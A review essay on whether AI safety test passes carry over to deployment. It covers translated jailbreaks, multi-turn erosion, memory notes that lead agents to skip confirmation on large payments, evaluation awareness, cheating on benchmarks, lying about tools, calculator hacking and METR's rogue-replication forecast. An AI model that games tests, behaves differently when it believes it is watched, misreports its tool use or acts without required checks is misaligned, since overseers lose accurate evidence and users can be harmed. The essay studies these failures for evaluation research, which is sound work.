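Translation used to be a serious weakness in models' safeguards. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding from late 2023 that translated requests could get past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time. The note also reports a new test of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, using requests machine-translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 English requests, but gave 35 (9.3%) to the 375 translated ones. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 4% on the rate of unsafe answers, but only for requests like the English ones, so the English result would have misled someone who planned to offer the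 model in Swahili. However, another AI model labelled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked those in Yoruba.

The largest developers seem to have mostly closed the safety gap between widely used languages, such as English and Chinese, and languages with less training data, such as Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older multilingual safety test, MultiJail, on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. For every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rates of unsafe responses in the two groups of languages were within one percentage point of each other. A pass in English is now better evidence about these models' refusals in Bengali than it was in 2023, at least for the kinds of request in that test.

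### Long conversations

Many safety tests score a single answer to a single request. In a longer conversation, the model's input also includes the user's earlier messages and its own answers. The model may then continue in the direction the conversation has taken, even when it would have refused the latest request sent alone.

Follow-up questions can quickly lead a model from safe answers to unsafe ones. *TAF-MED* (2026) reports 4,000 three-turn conversations with eight models, in which simulated users said they intended to treat themselves for a medical problem. The first answer was safe in 2,915 conversations, but 1,789 of these (61.4%) later included unsafe guidance, usually in the very next answer. The proportion ranged from 24.4% for Grok 4.3 to 96.2% for the worst model. GPT-5.4 Mini had a lower proportion than the worst model, at 70.9%, but gave more unsafe first answers (33.8% against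 25.8%), so an evaluator who scored only first answers would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

In some conversations, models' answers keep getting less safe for much longer. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tests models in conversations of up to 101 turns with simulated users who try to obtain harmful answers. On one starting prompt, the share of safe answers from gpt-oss-20b was 46% at the eleventh turn and 28% in the longest conversations. The lowest rate for any model was 15%. We can't conclude from these results that length alone was responsible, because the users' messages changed as well. We also can't infer much from them about friendly conversations of the same length.

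### Stored memory

Many agents write notes about a user's preferences, and their software loads these notes into later sessions, so one conversation can affect another. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a harmless preference is carried into a task where it doesn't belong.

Researchers first gave agents minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note, which the researchers loaded into a new session with much higher stakes. In one case, the agent had to handle a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions in fewer than 1% of attempts. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66–81% and Opus in 35–58%, depending on the kind of task. The notes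 came only from coding chores, but they affected everyday tasks about as much as coding tasks.

Part of the problem was that the notes left out the original context. For example, "No need to check with me" during a clean-up became a rule never to ask for confirmation. An agent that follows this rule will behave correctly during clean-ups but will also fail to check on every task where it should. A judge model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. Better notes would not completely solve the problem, because the two models still took unsafe actions in 10–60% of attempts when the researchers loaded the original conversation instead.

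Other harmless memories had different effects. After users complained that uncritical feedback had hurt them, Opus 4.7's notes led it to report nonexistent flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. In another experiment, agents correctly updated outdated software tests and took notes on how they did it. Those notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's rate of cheating on a later coding benchmark from 29% to 74%, but barely affected Claude Fable 5.

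The researchers deliberately chose later tasks that the memories did not fit, so these percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users will have such problems. But they show that a pass in a fresh session may not apply to an agent with weeks of notes. Each copy of a model can accumulate its own notes and history, so its behaviour may diverge from the tested model's over a long deployment.

### Changed rules in the outside world

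Software can become unsafe when the rules around it change, even if its code, memory and instructions stay the same. Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), using small programs that control what an AI agent is allowed to do. They started with correct programs and had AI models repeatedly edit them to use fewer resources. Each edited program had to pass a full set of tests before it could replace the previous one.

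One original program checked the user's permission before every protected action. To save work, an edited version stored the answer and checked again only when the version number of the user's access token changed. This was safe under the existing rules, because any change in permission also changed the version number. The researchers then introduced delegated permission, in which one person's access depends on a grant held by someone else. If that grant was withdrawn, the user lost permission but the version number stayed the same, so the edited program kept acting on the stored answer.

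New dependencies of this kind made 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol unsafe, although all had passed every earlier test. The original programs remained correct because they still checked permission each time. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often had the opposite fault and failed to complete permitted work, while those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct. The earlier tests couldn't show which programs would fail after the change, because none of the tests included the new rules. Someone who read the code might have noticed the assumption about version numbers.

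In another experiment, with 48 series of edits, software that chose programs by their original test scores kept an unsafe one in 22 series, even though a correct alternative was available each time. When the researchers updated the scores under the new rules, the software chose programs that passed the updated tests in all 48 series. Tests with new combinations of events still found three unsafe programs. All these programs were ordinary code, not neural networks, but a deployed AI system relies on both.

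### The test as a setting

A safety test is itself a setting, and a model may behave differently in it if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured several signs of this awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

The researchers first gave complete records of the model's work to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. This detector labelled 98.9–100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The tests included mathematics contests, coding tasks and tests for deception. Most of the judgements seemed to be based on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it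 mislabelled came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

These figures show that the tests are recognisable, but they don't show that GPT-5.2 behaved differently in them. The detector was given the finished record and asked directly whether it came from a test. The model that did the work was not asked this, and its reasoning may never have addressed it. Even if it did, the model may have acted the same way.

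Williams and colleagues therefore also searched the model's written reasoning. In two groups of alignment tests, which looked for deception and cheating, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about the oversight process more generally, which the researchers call metagaming, in 62–76% of samples from the alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations. Unprompted recognition was much rarer than the detector's near-perfect score might suggest, although a model can recognise a test without writing this down.

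The researchers also tried a more realistic test, in which the model writes the next reply in a real conversation from an earlier deployment. OpenAI uses the results to forecast failure rates after release. In these simulated deployments, all three signs of evaluation awareness appeared at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. When GPT-5.2 reasoned about evaluation or oversight, monitors judged that this affected its decisions more often in the alignment tests than in the simulated deployments. This is some evidence of an effect on behaviour, but it depends on how the monitors interpreted the model's reasoning. A direct comparison would involve giving the model the same task with and without a sign that it is a test.

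*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) compared models' answers with and without a statement that they were being tested. Twenty models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, played a national leader and rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of high and low values for the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated each scenario ten times in its ordinary form and ten times after the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

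The sentence lowered the average rating from 20.72 to 7.29, and every model became less willing to start a war. The drop was smallest for Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 5.41 points, and largest for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which fell from 26.83 to 0.06.

The reasons behind the ratings also seemed to change. Civilian victims had the largest effect on the ratings of three of the 20 models without the sentence, and of 12 with it. The chance of success had the largest effect for the rest. The main change was that success and domestic support counted for less. The average weight on civilian victims showed no clear increase once Chupilkin adjusted for the narrower range of ratings.

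This experiment shows that announcing a test can change behaviour, but the added sentence also mentions human values, and the models may have taken it as an instruction to act humanely. Chupilkin cannot separate the effect of "tested" from that of "alignment" or "human values", and does not claim that any model was deceptive. Subtler signs of a test, such as an exam-style question, could have a smaller effect or none.

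### What recognition does to a pass

A test can differ from real use in ways that matter even if the model does not detect that it is being tested. Gringras found that changing questions from multiple choice to an open format moved safety scores by about 5–20 points, depending on the benchmark. The scoring method changed too, so this does not mean that the model itself became more or less safe. A pass on a multiple-choice test supports a claim about multiple-choice answers. To extend that claim to ordinary conversation, an evaluator needs further evidence, which can come from testing the complete system on realistic tasks.

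If a model recognises a test but behaves as it would in real use, a pass is as informative as it would have been without recognition. Models may well behave this way in many tests. To establish this, an evaluator would have to find that clear signs of testing made little or no difference to the results.

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a pass shows only how it acts when it recognises one. Suppose a model has a fault that appears in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests, and that it recognises 98.9% of tests, the lowest rate in the OpenAI study. In 3,000 tests, it would mistake about 33 for real use and have about a 72% chance of passing them all. If it recognised every test, it would always pass. In real use, where it would mistake about 5% of conversations for tests, it would still fail in about 9,500 of every million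 conversations, whereas the 3/n upper bound from 3,000 passed tests would be 1,000 per million.

More tests of the same kind would help very little. Chupilkin recommends that evaluators compare tests that announce their purpose with tests that make it less obvious. This comparison can reveal a change in behaviour, but equal results are reassuring only if the model did not recognise the less obvious version as a test.

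## How well release tests have forecast behaviour in use

The experiments with system prompts, tools and stored notes show that a model can behave differently outside a test, but researchers chose most of those settings to provoke a difference. To learn how well release tests predict ordinary use, a developer has to record a forecast and then count what the released model does, much as researchers follow patients after a stress test. Williams and colleagues did this for four of OpenAI's chat models, in the same study that measured evaluation awareness.

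### Simulating a deployment

Their method, deployment simulation, starts with real conversations between users and the model already in service. The researchers pick a user's message at random and delete everything after it. The new model then writes the next reply. Another AI model, with fixed instructions, grades each reply for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies becomes the forecast. After release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real replies.

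The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation doesn't show how users would respond to it. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of self-harm, and most of the others involved misleading the user, for example by inventing facts. The sample is large enough to measure the rates of the more common kinds of misbehaviour fairly precisely, but the study covers only three changes of model, all within one company's series.

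The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts, hypotheses and scoring rules on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April. The model had been in use for weeks by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The main analysis uses the revised forecasts.

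### Predicting the direction of change

A developer deciding whether to release a model may first want to know which problems will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, whose difficult prompts are real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. These tests covered nine of the categories, giving 27 comparisons across the three changes of model.

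In 13 of the 27 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of these 13 cases (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the right direction for 84% of changes this large.

Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremism, such as praise or propaganda for extremist causes. All four models had a failure rate of zero on those prompts, so the tests predicted no change between models. In real use, the rate per 100,000 replies was 0.1 with GPT-5, 2.0 with GPT-5.1, 0.8 with GPT-5.2 and 4.6 with GPT-5.4. These numbers are small, however, since a rate of 2.0 per 100,000 means only about four cases in 200,000 replies.

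In the other 14 comparisons, where rates changed less, the simulation had no advantage. It predicted the right direction eight times, and the difficult prompts did so nine times. Wrong predictions about small changes matter less for a release decision, and some of those changes may be due to chance, but a developer can't know in advance which changes will be large.

### Predicting the rates

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared predicted and observed rates across 60 pairs of category and model. The two sets of rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would mean that they lay exactly on a straight line. The median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

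These figures are less impressive when compared with a much simpler forecast, which assumes that each kind of misbehaviour will be as common in the new model as in the previous one. Some kinds are always far more common than others, so any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will correlate highly with the observed rates. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the simpler forecast. Both have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

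Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would do better than this simple forecast. To test the prediction, they gave each forecast a score,

−[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N,

where p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies in the sample and K is the number that showed the misbehaviour. A lower score is better, because it means that the forecast made the observed count less surprising. The simulation had the lower score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so the result does not support the prediction.

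The table shows some of the rates behind this result, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

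The simulation predicted almost exactly that lies about tools would triple, which the simple forecast could not have done. It also predicted that invented facts would fall by half, but they became more common. These two results nearly cancelled out in the average score, which gives most weight to common misbehaviour. Without calculator hacking, the two methods would have scored almost the same.

The researchers point out that the simulation was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. But this comparison favours the simulation, because the simple forecast assumes no change and so its errors are largest where rates changed most. The simulation was more accurate in only three of the other nine categories.

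The simulation did better against the difficult prompts, scoring lower in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). This evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because the team found and corrected mistakes in its analysis after seeing the outcomes, and it says the result should not count as confirmatory. The original forecasts of 6 March were the only ones registered before release, and they did not significantly beat either alternative (p = 0.64 and p = 0.13).

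The difficult prompts were also at a disadvantage. OpenAI designed them to be hard, not to measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. To estimate rates from the results, the researchers fitted a separate line for each category to data from just three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, this method predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 11.4.

### The 21-fold error

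In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for information. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted that it would become about six times rarer with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5.2, but it became three times as common. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

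To find the cause, they ran the simulation again with conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment. The users' messages now came from the right period, so any remaining error had to be due to differences between the simulated system and the real one. These differences explained most of the largest errors. Without these differences, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

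The researchers suspect that the main problem was the software they used to generate test replies, which differed from the software that served users. They have since changed the test software. If they are right, the next forecasts should be considerably better, but only another release can test that. Even with the right weights and real conversations, the developer built a test system that behaved differently from the one in use, which shows how easily a test can depart from real use.

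### Variation within one deployment

The researchers also tracked how rates changed from week to week while the same model was in service. For a typical category, rates varied more within one deployment than from one model to the next. But in the categories that varied most, the biggest changes came with a new model.

OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these deployments, so some of the variation may come from changes to the system and some from changes in what people asked. The study can't separate the two, so it doesn't establish that timing matters more than the model.

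Chance probably contributed as well. The GPT-5.2 sample contained about 200,000 conversations from just over seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week if they were evenly distributed. Misbehaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations would then appear about three times a week, and a count that small can easily double or halve by chance.

A forecast that is accurate for a model's first weeks may be wrong a few months later. The GPT-5.4 outcomes came from a single fortnight beginning a week after release, so they don't show how long the forecasts remained accurate. Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations draw on the most recent conversations available, since their own samples covered longer periods.

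### New and rare failures

A forecast for 20 known categories would miss a new kind of misbehaviour, as OpenAI's release tests missed sycophancy in GPT-4o. The method therefore includes an automated search of the simulated replies for anything unfamiliar. The researchers knew of only one significant new misalignment in these deployments, calculator hacking, and found that the search would have revealed it before GPT-5.1's release. They call this limited evidence, because it concerns one fairly common behaviour and they ran the search after the release.

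Researchers searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new type of misalignment. They conclude that no new type occurred in more than about one in 35,000 replies. The 3/n bound for that sample would be about one in 233,000. Their limit is higher because they required at least ten examples of a new type and allowed for as many as ten types. The limit depends on the search catching every type that appears at least ten times.

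A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, yet it could happen dozens of times a week in a product as popular as ChatGPT. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages, and recommends red teaming and other targeted tests for rarer failures. A larger sample would not help if the failure depends on something only the new model can do, because users of the old model may never have asked for it.

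Another limit is that the same grader labels both the simulated replies and the real ones. If it can't recognise a kind of deception, that deception would be missing from both counts, and the forecast would still look accurate. Many of the misalignment graders also rely on the model's written reasoning, which may not always show what the model is doing. In the EVAREST study, by contrast, researchers checked stress test results against national records of heart attacks and deaths.

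### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators can't normally see users' private conversations with a company's models. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether public conversations could replace them. They used WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users shared in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Five newer models each wrote a new final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations.

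The forecast rates had a correlation of 0.65 with the rates in real use, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, which covered three of the models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

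The forecasts are useful to someone without access to private data, but too imprecise to show that a model meets a strict limit. They were much worse for categories connected with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work. This is unsurprising, because about two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages and 3% were a single greeting.

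The forecasts were only somewhat worse on average when the grader couldn't see the models' reasoning, which outside evaluators usually can't see either. The average error for misalignment categories rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that Anthropic's Petri tool had also tested, the two methods produced almost the same ranking (rank correlation 0.97). Petri generates conversations designed to reveal serious misalignment, so the agreement could mean that ordinary chats can help reveal serious risks. But both methods may mainly measure general quality, such as how often a model makes things up. Agreement between two tests also doesn't show that either predicts what happens after release.

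### Coding agents

The chat study leaves out much of what people now do with these models. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, software that other companies build on the models, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. They also excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. A low rate of misbehaviour in the remaining chats is weak evidence of how an agent that can spend hours editing files and sending messages will behave.

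Agents are harder to simulate because each step depends on the results of earlier ones. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict, so the researchers had another AI model invent the tools' responses. That model could consult the original record, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past responses and read-only versions of network services.

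They tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. A judge model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them; guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates in simulated and real sessions. These results show that the simulated environment was realistic for a model already in use, but they do not test whether it can forecast a new model's behaviour.

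OpenAI has since used the method for releases. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) predicted that GPT-5.5 would be slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in internal coding work, though nearly all the misbehaviour was minor. For both models, 0.01% of cases reached the second-highest severity level and none reached the highest. OpenAI called its chat forecasts "still experimental" and acknowledged that some had significant biases.

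In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a sentence to its discussion of the alignment tests, saying that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Both simulations used work by the company's own staff, who may give agents different tasks than customers do.

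*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks revealed failures that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed. The company paused access to the model.

### Evidence from outside OpenAI

Evidence from other researchers is mostly about why it is hard to predict behaviour in use from test scores. A follow-up study has to count outcomes, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that, for most risks, systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI harms remain limited.

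*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that the designers of safety benchmarks rarely specify what real quantity a score represents. A model that scores 98% fails half as many tests as one that scores 96%, but it may not be half as dangerous. The review also found that 68% of the benchmarks surveyed test isolated exchanges.

The score can also depend on how evaluators run the test. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and concluded that their scores are not fixed properties of a model. The benchmarks measured concrete harms reasonably well but did much worse on categories that depend on social norms or context.

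Results from one deployed system may not carry over to another. In an experiment with 180 transcripts, Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three leading models the same instructions to help users check their answers. The instructions raised one model to the top score and had no measurable effect on another. None of the 11 benchmarks they reviewed measured this kind of help, so a developer could not have predicted the difference from benchmark scores.

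*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), an outside study, examined eight weeks of incidents in a single AI agent system in use, focusing on failures that raised no alarm. The system's unit tests, which check small pieces of software separately, caught almost none of these failures. People noticed about 70% of the failures while using the system, and the failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. Because the study focused on silent failures, it can't show how often the tests worked, and unit tests are not safety evaluations. But the longest-lasting failures arose where parts of the system met, such as between the stored code and the running version, and testing each part alone would probably miss them.

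## How long a pass is relied on and what should end it

Cardiologists stop relying on a normal stress test when its warranty period ends. AI evaluators can also put a time limit on their conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, did so in its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR concluded that further development over the next six months would pose little risk of two particular kinds if existing trends continued.

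### METR's six-month claim

One risk was that AI systems would speed up AI research more than tenfold. The other was "rogue replication", in which AI systems obtain the resources they need to run independently of people and evade attempts to shut them down. Either could come from a model that a company uses only internally, so METR tried to estimate an upper limit on how capable OpenAI's models might be by the following spring.

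The calculation started from the model's 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model should complete half the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

Time horizons had grown roughly exponentially for several years, so METR extended the trend:

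H(t) = H₀ × 2^((t + 60)/d).

H₀ is the measured horizon, t is the number of days since the measurement, and d is the number of days the horizon takes to double. The extra 60 days are there in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally. METR resampled its data many times to get plausible combinations of H₀ and d, and took the 97.5th percentile of the results. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that most other reasonable ways of extending the trend would give a horizon below 20 hours.

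METR considered even 20 hours too short for either threat. To speed up research tenfold, a company would need to automate almost all its engineering, because checking AI-written code in detail often takes a person more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. A model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail half of all 20-hour tasks. METR had also found that agents did worse in real settings than in its tests. Some could solve hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

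The claim assumed no major algorithmic breakthrough, no unusually large increase in computing power, and no important change in the model's architecture, training incentives or what it could access. METR also relied on statements from OpenAI that it had not verified, including that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR did not assess the model's alignment, its potential for misuse or the risk that it would sabotage work at an AI company. It had been making such projections for only about eight months.

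### What METR measured in 2026

The released OpenAI models that METR measured stayed below the worst case during the forecast period, although the evidence is incomplete. METR added GPT-5.4 to its results in April 2026. An AI-generated news article, Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, gives the model's horizon as about 5.7 hours, or about 13 hours if successful cheating counts as success.

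METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime. In January 2026, it reported that the new tasks raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Recent models tended to score higher on the new tasks than on the old ones, so the change probably makes GPT-5.4's result look closer to the old limit than it was.

GPT-5.6 Sol came just after the six months ended. In June, METR estimated its horizon at 11.3 hours (confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) when it counted cheating as failure, and at more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same choice had raised the estimate only from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. METR considered none of the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. It concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, relying partly on other benchmarks and the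 general trend.

These results are consistent with the forecast, but they can't confirm it. METR's list of results, as updated in May, had no figure for GPT-5.5, and the forecast also covered internal models that outsiders could not test. METR had also warned by then that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so it could not have reliably determined whether a model had passed 20 hours. The conclusion about risk is even harder to check. If the chance of a disaster had been 5%, far higher than METR believed, six months would still probably have passed without one.

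METR's later reports are more tentative, and their main claims concern the present. METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It nevertheless concluded in June that the model was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In September, METR asked whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research at that time, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model.

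The observations in the November report on Claude Mythos 5.2 are dated 23 September, almost seven weeks before publication. In the report, METR refers readers to a newer assessment based on much more internal information, where the snapshot METR had tested is called "Model 3 Early". Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. A six-month forecast is difficult when its starting point is so uncertain.

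### Dates, measured changes and listed events

METR's claim had an expiry date, but a break in the trend or a new kind of access could have ended it sooner. A developer can use the same three conditions to decide when to stop relying on a pass.

An expiry date is easy to apply, and it prompts a new test even when nobody has noticed a change, which is useful because users' requests and outside rules can change while the system stays the same. But any fixed interval is somewhat arbitrary. A six-month limit is too long if the developer fine-tunes the model next week, and it may force an unnecessary test if little has changed.

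A developer can instead retest after a measured change in computing power, capability or behaviour. Computing power is the easiest to measure, and a developer can measure it before training finishes. It is a reasonable guide to large gains in capability but a poor guide to safety, since a short round of fine-tuning on harmless examples uses little computing power and can remove many of a model's refusals. Changes in capability and behaviour are more relevant, but someone has to run tests to find them.

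*RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language models safely, gives a simple measure of behavioural change between two versions of a system:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)].

For each request x, g records the type of outcome, such as an answer, a refusal or a referral to a person. D is the share of requests for which this type differs between the old and new versions. If an update turns 30 refusals into answers and 30 answers into refusals among 1,000 requests, the overall refusal rate stays the same, but D is 6%, and the developer can read the 60 affected cases. D misses a change from a safe answer to a dangerous one, because both count as answers. It also needs a baseline, which the developer can get by running the old version twice to measure ordinary variation.

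The third method is to list events that end a pass, such as a new tool, a new system prompt or a launch in another country. The developer knows about most of these events in advance and can test before they happen. But the list covers only changes that someone thought to include. It also wouldn't have helped xAI in July 2025, when an update mistakenly added old instructions to Grok's prompt, unless the company had checked the prompt automatically.

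Companies and regulators have combined these methods. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, set a target of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework also covers significant changes in how the company deploys a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. Under the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as for models that have not changed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised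 their frameworks, so their figures here may no longer be current.

Developers sometimes extend an earlier conclusion to a new model by comparing it with the model they already assessed. In July 2026, Anthropic supported its assessment of Claude Opus 5 partly by noting that it was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. It also tested Opus 5's own alignment. In September, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 in biology and chemistry tests. But when tested as an agent without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared.

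### Safety margins

A developer that tests only occasionally needs to act before a model reaches a dangerous level, because the model could pass that level between tests. The usual solution is a safety margin, in which evaluators look for warning signs at a lower level and treat them as the limit.

The size of the margin depends on how fast the capability grows and how long the developer may take to test again and respond. If the dangerous level is L, the longest delay is T days and the capability doubles every d days, the warning level should be no higher than

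L / 2^(T/d).

Suppose a time horizon of 20 hours were dangerous, although METR thought the dangerous level was higher. With a delay of six months, the warning level would be about 9.3 hours if the horizon doubled every 165 days, or about 7.6 hours with METR's revised doubling time of 131 days. The measurement is also uncertain. The upper end of METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about 2.2 times its central estimate, and allowing for a similar error would lower the 7.6-hour warning level to about 3.5 hours. A model with an estimated horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would pass narrowly.

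This method works best for capabilities that grow fairly steadily. It can't protect against a sudden jump, which is why METR excluded algorithmic breakthroughs from its claim. The method is also much less suitable for refusals and other behaviour. The same training can remove most of one model's refusals while barely affecting another's, so a developer could not choose one margin that suits both.

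### Whether anyone outside can see a change

A rule that ends a pass after an update is useful only to people who know about the update. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined whether outsiders can tell that an update has happened. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects users without public disclosure. It may alter the weights, a filter, the system prompt or the rules for choosing which model receives a request.

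They scored nine companies that offer their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, on 29 questions about public documents and standard access for programmers. The average score was 44% of the maximum. They also examined seven services that host other companies' models.

| What the company provides | Number out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 |
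| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Instructions for choosing a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| A list showing which snapshot each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way for outsiders to match the model they receive to the one tested | 0 |

Anthropic is the company that names the snapshot, but Abraham and Bucknall count this as only a partial success because some of its published results come from other snapshots. Programmers can request a dated version of GPT-5, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but OpenAI's safety report uses the names "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" and doesn't identify which dated version produced its results. DeepSeek used one name, "deepseek-chat", for a succession of models across ten documented releases in 19 months.

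The audit measures what companies disclose, and they may keep much better records internally. It does not show that companies neglect safety testing or that most of them secretly change their models. Many publish detailed results, and outsiders know what happened to "deepseek-chat" from DeepSeek's release notes. One person assigned the audit's scores, although a second checked the evidence behind them.

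*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a smaller audit presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reached a similar conclusion. It covered seven model developers and six hosting companies, and none of the 13 published enough information to connect a safety evaluation to the system in use.

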